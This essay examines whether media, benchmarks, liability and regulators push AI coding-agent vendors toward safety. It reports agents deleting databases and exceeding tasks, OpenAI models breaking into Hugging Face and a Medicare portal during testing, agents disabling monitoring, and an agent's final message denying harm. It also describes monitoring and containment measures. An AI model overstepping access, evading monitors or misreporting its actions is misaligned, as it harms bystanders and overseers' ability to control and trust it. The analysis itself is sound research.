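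After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against every American nuclear power operator, and the companies realised that any of them could ruin the rest. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and report on their safety. Operators must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect their premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself. He adds that government regulators can revoke a licence when pressure from other companies fails, and that the threat of stricter regulation helps keep the arrangement going.

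So a shared reputation can lead firms to neglect safety or to police each other, and the nuclear companies began policing each other only after a disaster. Agent vendors might find this easier to do, because Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An agreement among those three companies could therefore affect most of the market. But it would miss many of the faults. Zhong and colleagues traced 168 of their 290 reports at least partly to the model, and 218 at least partly to the software around it, which each vendor builds for itself.

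## Whether publicity and testing can make unsafe agents visible

Most buyers can't observe enough sessions to learn how often an agent destroys data, and vendors rarely tell them. But journalists can report cases where an agent deleted a database, and researchers can test several agents on the same task before anyone buys them. If buyers acted on this information, a careless vendor would lose sales even among customers it had never harmed.

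### Users who follow the news

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when people copy what has worked for others. Each round of the game pairs one user with one vendor, whose product is either safe or unsafe. The vendor earns *b* if the user adopts the product, and making it safe costs an extra *c*. The user gains from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart.

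Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow a media outlet's recommendations. Good outlets investigate each vendor and judge it correctly with probability *q*, but users have to pay for their reports. Bad outlets guess, and their reports are free. The table shows what a vendor earns from each kind of user, using values from one of the published simulations (*b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9).

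| User | Safe vendor earns | Unsafe vendor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | *b* − *c* = 0.30 | *b* = 0.40 |
| Adopts nothing | −*c* = −0.10 | 0 |
| Follows a bad outlet | 0.5*b* − *c* = 0.10 | 0.5*b* = 0.20 |
| Follows a good outlet | *qb* − *c* = 0.26 | (1 − *q*)*b* = 0.04 |

A safe vendor earns 0.22 more than an unsafe one from a user who follows a good outlet, and 0.10 less from anybody else. If *g* is the share of users who follow good outlets, safety pays when

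*g* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

With these values, *g* has to exceed about 31%. The other 69% of users can ignore the news and still get safe products. If good outlets were right only 75% of the time, half of all users would have to follow them. At 62.5% accuracy or less, vendors would have no incentive to make safe products even if every user followed them.

Users and vendors change their behaviour as they see what works. In the equations, a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than its group's average. In simulations with 100 users and 50 vendors, a player compares its earnings with those of a random member of its own group and is more likely to copy that member the further behind it is. Players also occasionally try a random strategy.

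When most vendors are safe, users no longer have a reason to read reports about them. In the same simulation, reading a good outlet's reports lowers a user's payoff by 0.05, adopting a safe product raises it by 0.4, and adopting an unsafe one lowers it by 0.8. Once about 88% of vendors are safe, users do slightly better by adopting everything without reading the reports. Readership then drops below 31%, and unsafe vendors start to earn more and spread until the reports are worth reading again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues saw this cycle repeat throughout their simulations.

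Sometimes the market collapses instead. If fewer than about 30% of vendors start out safe, even a user with good reports does better by adopting nothing, and a vendor without customers has no reason to pay for safety. In a version where reports cost 0.1, the equations led from 38.6% of almost 1.2 million starting points to a market with no safe products and no users, but simulated players escaped this state because a few of them tried something new. Safe development also generally broke down when safety cost vendors more than about 0.25 or reports cost users more than about 0.35.

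For coding agents, the doubtful number is *q*, because the model assumes that a good outlet can usually tell which vendors are careless before the user buys, whereas most news about agents describes a loss that has already happened. The model also leaves out biased outlets and users who hear conflicting reports. It treats every unsafe product as worse than no product, although many customers would sensibly buy a slightly careless agent if they had no safer choice.

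An outlet also needs a reason to investigate. An earlier model by many of the same researchers, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, adds regulators and gives media commentators interests of their own. A commentator who investigates pays a cost *k* and is always right, while one who doesn't is wrong with probability *w*. Users who follow the advice reward a correct recommendation with a reputational gain *R* and punish a wrong one with a loss *L*. Investigating pays when

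share of users who follow the advice × *w* × (*R* + *L*) > *k*

With *w* = 0.5, *R* = *L* = 1 and an investigation cost of *k* = 0.5, which are among the published values, investigating is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the advice. If investigating costs 5, it is never worthwhile, even if *R* is also 5. When Balabanova and colleagues assumed that commentators reported the facts about developers, the developers made safe products without strict regulation. That result therefore depends on somebody paying for the reporting, perhaps a charity or university that doesn't need to earn the money back from readers.

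### Users who stop checking

People who have used a product for months without trouble tend to stop looking for information about it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and models repeated interactions between users and vendors. Some users always adopt the product and never check it, and others never adopt it. A third group checks every round and stops using the product after finding it unsafe. Two other types do the same until they see several safe or several unsafe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally.

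In the main example, each adoption earns the vendor 4, safety costs 0.5, and regulators fine an unsafe vendor as little as 0.1. A safe vendor therefore earns 3.5 per round, whether the user checks or always adopts. An unsafe vendor earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, but averages only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first of ten rounds. Users don't need to check constantly. Someone who checks three times and then a quarter of the time makes fewer than half as many checks as someone who checks every round.

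Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: nobody adopts unsafe products, nearly everyone adopts unsafe products, or nearly everyone adopts safe ones. Widespread use of unsafe products is stable when they still benefit users and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. This looks like the most likely bad outcome for agents, since even a careless agent can save a programmer a lot of work. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one 2. A vendor that cuts safety gains 0.4 per round after the fine, and the user loses 2.

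The vendor has then shifted the risk onto users who trust it. Bashir and colleagues warn that companies can keep increasing this risk if users trust them fully, and recommend that policymakers keep the cost of checking low. In their simulations, a low checking cost led vendors to make safe products even though the fine was only a fifth of the cost of safety. At a higher checking cost, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed and became wary again.

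The danger may be greater for agents than in this model. Here a vendor never changes between safe and unsafe while dealing with a user, so after three good rounds the user knows what the fourth will be like. An agent vendor can replace the underlying AI model or loosen a filter after its customers have stopped checking, and their earlier checks are then weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

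A public list of failures could make checking easier. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures and security flaws that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and news reports, then removed 115 by merging duplicates. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation, but the researchers didn't reproduce the events. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

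The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. It classifies the database deletion by Replit's agent as actual harm, and the flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
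| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

So 38% of the records involve real harm, but this doesn't mean that 38% of agent failures hurt somebody. If security researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the percentage would have fallen without any change in the agents. Some records also don't involve an agent's own actions. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involve real harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

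The registry can't show how often agents fail because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. Suppose a careless agent destroys data in 1 session in 10,000 and runs a million sessions, while a careful one does so in 1 in 100,000 and runs 50 million. The careless agent causes 100 losses and the careful one 500, so a buyer who avoided the agent with more reported losses would avoid the safer one. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, an outlet that regularly made this mistake would have a *q* below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and following it would reward carelessness.

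Counts also depend on who publishes. A vendor that discloses its own failures, as OpenAI has begun to do, looks worse than one that doesn't. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to rank vendors. They also count a campaign with thousands of victims as one record, the same as a single lost folder.

Among the 336 records, real harm appears in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and only 8% of those involving systems that wait for approval. This gap is also misleading as evidence for permission prompts, because it mostly reflects how the records reached the registry. Only 25 records involve systems that wait for approval, and 23 of those are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which hardly ever involve real harm for any kind of system.

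The registry is more useful for learning what can go wrong. Buyers can see from its 92 failures that involved no attacker that a vendor's tests against attacks leave out an important kind of accident. A company could pick the cases closest to its own work and ask a vendor what would stop each one. The company would learn less about which safeguards work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish how any safeguard performed.

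### Dramatic stories and misplaced blame

News coverage favours losses that make a good story. PocketOS's nine-second deletion drew millions of views, while the Railway customer who had lost a volume eleven days earlier got a reply in a support thread. Nearly all the famous cases are deletions, which gives vendors another reason to neglect data corruption that is hard to notice.

Reporters can also get the cause of an incident wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two described the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season. This appears to be the case that Tom's Hardware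 had attributed to an agent. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The press usually gets the basic event right, with only two contradictions in 253. The cause is harder to establish because, as Wang and colleagues note, reports seldom include the exact model, its instructions or the conversation that led to the harmful step. The agent's own account isn't a reliable substitute. In their tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

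Readers may not be able to tell which product to avoid, even from a correct account of a failure. PocketOS's loss, for example, involved a model, an agent and a hosting service from three different companies, as well as the firm's own stray token.

### Comparing agents on harmless tasks

Testers can run different agents on the same tasks, so they know how many sessions each agent had. They have only recently begun testing for overeager actions this way. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper that measures them.

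*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 500 harmless tasks that tempt an agent to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustration, three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

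A program scores each run by checking the agent's commands and the files it leaves behind. To check that each task could distinguish careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues first ran it with cautious, moderate and reckless scripts. They kept the task only if the reckless script crossed more limits than the cautious one. They then ran about 7,500 sessions with four agents and six models.

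Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model they used. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. It also completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the others, so its caution didn't prevent it from doing the work in this test. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the scoring program had caught every real case of overstepping, but about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

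A buyer might reasonably have chosen OpenHands at this point. Then several of the same researchers tested the agents again. In Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, four agents and five models produced 10,000 runs, and 19.5% of them overstepped. Both benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) ran the same version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all four agents, with very different results:

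| Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overstepped in the first benchmark | Overstepped in SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the best of the four to the worst, partly because *SNARE* searches for weaknesses. It starts with a pool of 1,000 tasks and tests each type of overstepping at least 15 times. It then spends more of its runs on the types it has already found in that agent, and adds pressure, such as a claim that the work is urgent. Its figures therefore measure how often testers can provoke an agent to overstep, which is higher than the rate in ordinary work.

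The scoring also changed, with *SNARE* counting a run as overeager if the agent adds or removes any file the task didn't call for, even if the user wouldn't have minded. An agent that habitually leaves working files behind would therefore score badly even if it endangered nothing. Neither benchmark separately reports how often agents destroy valuable data, which is the figure most buyers would want.

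Still, GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate in all four agents in *SNARE*, from 4.8% in Gemini CLI to 22.6% in OpenHands. OpenAI had trained its Codex models to leave users' edits alone, which may have made them less likely to overstep in general. But the choice of agent accounted for 56% of the variation in rates, the choice of model for 21%, and the combination of the two for the rest. A buyer can therefore learn little about a product from a score for its model alone.

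### Rebuilding past accidents

A buyer may care less about invented tasks than about whether an agent would repeat a known disaster. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations. They used AI agents to do most of the work, in three steps:

1. Find the most detailed account of the incident and write down the hazard it blames.
2. Build a simulation with that hazard, and a control version that is otherwise the same but lacks it.
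3. Run current models in both, and have a program inspect the result for damage.

In the scenario based on Replit's accident, the user asks the agent to fix a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports Replit's decision to separate the databases, since the agents ran the tests in both versions but destroyed live records only when the database was shared.

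Across all the simulations, GPT-5.6-luna caused the reported harm in 18% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. None exceeded 1% in the controls. These rates are far above those of ordinary use, because every simulation contains a hazard that has already led an agent to cause harm. The headline reproduction rate of 89% is a little generous, since it includes cases that only older models repeated and others reproduced after the researchers changed the simulation. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced 57 of the 108 cases, or 53%.

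Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm in the cases where each model had most often repeated it. A note stating both the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would wipe the live database, cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm to 1 session in 40, but the other models still caused harm in up to 62%. Repeating the user's rule barely helped, which fits Jason Lemkin's experience of writing instructions in capital letters.

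Asking for confirmation worked best. In 135 sessions where a simulated user had to approve important actions, no model caused harm. But the simulated user always noticed when an action went beyond the task, unlike the human testers in Anthropic's study. GPT-5.6-luna also completed fewer tasks with confirmation, 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

### Whether the products differ enough to choose between them

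On this evidence, a buyer who wants to avoid data loss has little reason to prefer one leading agent to another. Most of the simulations used a common test program instead of the real products. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the destructive cases in Codex CLI (with GPT-5.6-sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6), with approval prompts off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, both in the case where the agent copies placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. In the Replit case, both stopped and asked for permission.

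Thirty sessions are too few to reveal a small difference, or to distinguish an agent that destroys data once in 10,000 sessions from one that does so once in 100,000. They do rule out a large gap on these particular accidents, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise found the major companies' models about equally reliable overall.

The buyer's set-up seems to matter much more than the choice of model. In the simulations, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. Moving the live database out of the agent's reach is therefore likely to protect a company better than switching models. The 2% doesn't cover differences between finished products, though, and SNARE suggests the software around the model can matter a great deal.

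A large company could run its own comparison, using copies of its projects and its agents' real permissions. It could afford the computing, since SNARE's 10,000 runs cost about $1,000 in model use, and running the rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. The company would still need staff to design the tasks and judge the results, and would have to repeat the work when the vendor changed the model.

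### When vendors prepare for the test

If buyers did start choosing agents by their scores, vendors could raise the scores without making the agents much safer. While designing their first benchmark, Qu and colleagues found an example of how this might happen. They gave Claude Code 76 tasks, each with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the passage raised the share of tasks in which the agent overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

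*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* interprets this as the agent recognising a familiar kind of sentence instead of working out the limits of the task. That may be right, but a person who understood the task would also make fewer mistakes if told the limits. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, in a larger set of tasks that varied in other ways too. Under either explanation, a test that states the limits makes the agent look safer than it will be for users who don't state them.

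Narrow safeguards can similarly fail when the situation changes. In the rebuilt incidents, checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of forbidden actions and spending limits, limited harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 7 of 144 sessions. When the researchers varied the situation to get around the check, harm occurred in 22 of 69 sessions. A vendor that blocked only the command behind a publicized incident could therefore pass a test that recreated it, while its agent could still cause harm in a different situation.

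There is little sign so far that models have memorised the published cases. Three models were shown the opening of each simulation and identified the right incident in only 12 of 108, and those 12 produced harm about as reliably as the rest. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not repeat five accidents that at least four of the earlier models had repeated, including the iCloud deletion. Anthropic may have fixed those specific failures or made the model more careful in general. Its harm rate across the 63 simulations it completed was 12%, compared with 15% to 35% for the others, which is weak evidence of a general improvement.

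Testers can make it harder for vendors to prepare agents for specific test tasks by keeping some tasks private and replacing them regularly. They would have to test the complete product, since a vendor can change the prompts or filters without changing the model. Buyers would also need to see how many tasks the agent finished, because an agent can avoid harmful actions, such as deleting a database, by refusing to do anything.

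## When the cost falls on someone other than the vendor's customer

Comparative tests help people who choose which agent to use, but an agent can also hurt people who never chose it. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in April 2026 were PocketOS's customers and had no dealings with Cursor or Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that didn't involve Hugging Face. Users' reactions will probably restrain a vendor least in cases like these, where several suppliers share the blame or the victim bought nothing.

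### How a supply chain divides the cost of accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, and the provider pays nothing. The game has four steps:

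1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

More safety training means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. Let *x* be the amount of training behind a firm's version of the model, counting the firm's own work and the useful part of the provider's. The firm's cost per sale is

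*a* + *b*/*x*^*β*

where *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and *β* sets how fast training reduces it. A firm keeps adding training until one more example costs as much as it saves. If *β* = 1, so that doubling the training halves the accident cost, the firm stops at

*x* = √(*A* × *b*/*λ*)

Here *λ* is the price of a training example and *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its cost per sale.

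Competition makes *A* larger for a single firm than for the industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it counts those sales as a gain even though its rivals lose them. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm as to the industry. The firm therefore aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

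This is nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it happens because accidents cost the firm money. But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. With more firms, each has smaller sales and profits, and in the model each sets a lower safety target.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it benefits from safety only through higher fees. Suppose extra training would cost it $30,000 and save each of five firms $10,000. The firms would save $50,000 in total, but if the provider and each firm split that firm's savings evenly, the provider recovers only $25,000 and doesn't do the training. As a group, the firms would be happy to make up the difference, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay for its rivals' savings. With seven firms, the provider would recover $35,000 and go ahead, so a provider with many customers has more reason to invest.

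Making the provider legally responsible may not increase safety. Tsoy finds that if the law only makes the provider pay part of what firms already pay for harm, the provider raises its fees and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. But liability for harm that nobody in the chain was paying for increases safety if training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, this liability mainly reduces profits, which can lead everyone to spend less on safety.

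### Who bore the cost at PocketOS

In these terms, Anthropic was the provider and Cursor was one of the competing firms, so Cursor should have borne the cost of the deletion and had a strong reason to prevent another. But Jer Crane directed much of his anger at Railway, which is outside the chain, and nothing published shows that Cursor lost money over the incident. Under the formula with *β* = 1, a firm that bears only a quarter of the cost of its accidents aims for half as much safety training as one that bears the full cost.

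PocketOS itself is a better match for the competing firm in the model. It used an agent to get work done more cheaply, it bore much of the loss, and its customers could move to other rental software. It should therefore have been willing to pay more for a safer agent, and that willingness is supposed to put pressure on Cursor and Anthropic. But the firms in the model know how safe the product is when they negotiate the fee, and a small subscriber usually doesn't.

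Unlike the provider in Tsoy's model, Anthropic had some reputation at stake, because it sells an agent that competes with Cursor and headlines named its AI model. Tsoy's model also doesn't include a company like Railway, which could limit the damage without supplying the agent. Railway fixed its part even though the blame was divided among three companies, but its fix didn't change the agent's judgment.

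Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. In the model, harm affects a firm's decisions only if it damages the firm's reputation or brings a penalty. An extension adds consumers' uncompensated harm to the measure of welfare, but the model doesn't include people outside the market.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

OpenAI's models harmed several such outsiders in 2026, most seriously in the July break-in at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and passwords, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that they broke into four other services,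 which OpenAI hadn't named. OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working, so an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber would have noticed nothing.

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed public and restricted files linked to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about this on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company said the agent saw aggregate data and file names but no patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected.

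OpenAI's agents had also filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts, as outside researchers reported on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

The earlier calculation gives caution no value to the vendor when the victim has no subscription to cancel. Suppose a testing programme has a 2% chance each year of causing a break-in that would cost a bystander $10 million, and monitoring would prevent it for $100,000 a year. The monitoring would prevent $200,000 of expected harm a year, twice what it costs. But it saves the vendor money on average only if the break-in would cost the vendor more than $5 million in damages, fines, lost business or harm to its own systems.

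OpenAI protected its customers better than it protected bystanders. It acknowledges that its products had safeguards the July test lacked. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. Some of that gap was deliberate, because the test was meant to show what the models could do with fewer restrictions. But monitoring wouldn't have defeated that purpose, and OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

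### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by halting research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume after a separate review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in some training of the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

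OpenAI also tightened containment by isolating the computers on which models run code and cutting more of them off from the internet. It designed the new controls so that one breach wouldn't be enough to reach the outside world.

The third change was an automatic check, in which detectors monitor the models as they work and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If the alert is among the most severe, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A check that can take an hour would be too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, but it could have interrupted the July break-in, which lasted days. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, an expense that buyers of its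 products can't see.

On 26 August OpenAI said it was expanding the use of automated graders in training. These graders reward a model for asking for clarification, or stopping safely, when a task is broken or impossible. This comes closer to teaching models to ask at the right times than anything vendors are known to have done after their agents deleted customers' data. However, the change applies only to tasks that the model can't complete properly.

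OpenAI also held back models. On 7 August it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In a November post, "Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

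None of the changes on the list relies on being able to undo an action, which makes sense because nobody can take back private data once it has been copied. The table lists these changes next to the main public complaints.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure from outside | What OpenAI did | Kind of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Disclosed its role and halted riskier research runs | Containment |
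| 7 August | – | Slowed Astra's release | Delayed release |
| Around 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action | – | – |
| 18 August | – | Announced the training pause, isolation and monitoring | Delay, containment and an automatic check |
| 26 August | – | Published its technical report and described new training | Asking, or stopping |
| 4–6 September | Researchers exposed the wiki posts; news broke of a California investigation | Promised rules for reporting incidents | Disclosure |
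| 10 September | – | Told Australia about the Medicare portal | Disclosure |
| 16 September | – | Published the rules and six incidents | Disclosure |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister complained publicly | – | – |
| 28 September | – | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra reported | Withheld release |
| 16 November | California sued | – | – |

Disclosure isn't one of the five kinds of caution, because it doesn't make an agent safer or limit the damage the agent can do. But it lets other people demand those changes.

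### Whether customers, governments or staff forced the changes

There is little sign that customers did. Work on OpenAI's commercial products continued throughout the pause, and Altman, its chief executive, told followers on X that the company still expected to release new models soon. Business customers may have asked difficult questions in private. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected public share sale, which gave it reason to reassure investors.

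GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which customers would have discovered. OpenAI may well have shelved it partly to avoid their complaints, so the argument that users punish errors fits this decision better than it fits the August changes.

The California lawsuit can't have caused those changes, because the state filed it 90 days after OpenAI announced the pause, but the threat of legal action could have. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement that included commitments on security, so the company knew he could put pressure on it.

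Attorneys general from 15 other states also wrote to OpenAI. They told it to keep its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* is undated, so the letter may have come before or after the August announcement. Sanders's threat came just over a week before the announcement, according to TechSpot, but OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release and could hardly have designed the new safeguards in that time.

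Staff may have had some influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. This is plausible because the company can't easily replace them, but Freedman is an outsider, and the article doesn't quote any of the four giving safety as a reason for leaving.

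OpenAI says it introduced new safeguards because its models had become more dangerous. Its internal policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and in early August it decided it couldn't rule this out for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. The second account is easier to believe, because the halt to riskier research runs came immediately after the break-in and the new isolation rules fit what had gone wrong.

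Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim to have acted on its own judgment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had already paused internal access to another model after seeing new kinds of failure. It was published on 20 July, a day before OpenAI revealed its role in the break-in but four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

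Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to pause. So a break-in doesn't always lead a company to stop training, although Anthropic's incident was different and apparently less serious.

### OpenAI's critics and the California suit

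Some critics doubted that OpenAI was being candid. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He also noted that hacking laws generally require that someone broke in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If that requirement protects companies whose agents act without instructions, ordinary hacking law gives them little reason to be careful.

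Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. It's unclear whether OpenAI agreed to provide the computing.

Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state argues OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. The case doesn't depend on showing that OpenAI meant to hack anybody. California wants a judge to order different practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away those profits would remove the gain from skipping precautions, even if the victims' losses were small.

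Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and counts 80 known incidents. The state's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI has partly conceded this, writing that some early warning signs should have triggered a faster response. The suit also cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so the August changes hadn't fully solved the problem.

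OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The point about other companies is fair, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI tested its models without adequate precautions.

### Pressure that doesn't come from users

These cases provide little evidence that users punish errors. OpenAI made expensive changes after harming people who weren't its customers, with no known loss of business. The cases better support the broader argument that vendors become more careful when the consequences of a failure reach them by any route. Here the possible routes included damage to OpenAI's own network, demands from officials, the risk of losing staff, and a policy the company had already written. Their effects can't be measured separately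 because they all operated within a few weeks of each other.

The difference between the July break-in and the Medicare case is consistent with this. The break-in hit OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face had already publicised it. OpenAI stopped some of its work almost immediately. The Medicare breach hurt only an outsider that apparently didn't know about it, and no specific safeguard is known to have followed. Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the break-in was far more serious.

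Outside pressure is clearest in OpenAI's disclosures. On 5 September, a day after the researchers published, the company acknowledged that it had kept quiet about the wiki and promised reporting rules, which it issued eleven days later. One of the first six reports described a model that had left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Customers had no way of knowing about such behaviour during training, so they could hardly have demanded an explanation.

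Companies can also withdraw commitments that nobody else enforces. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its own policy during its pause. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure, which here favours releasing models sooner.

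The reporting rules are also voluntary, so OpenAI can decide not to report an incident. A customer will normally notice if their database disappears, but an outsider may not know an agent was ever there unless the vendor tells them.
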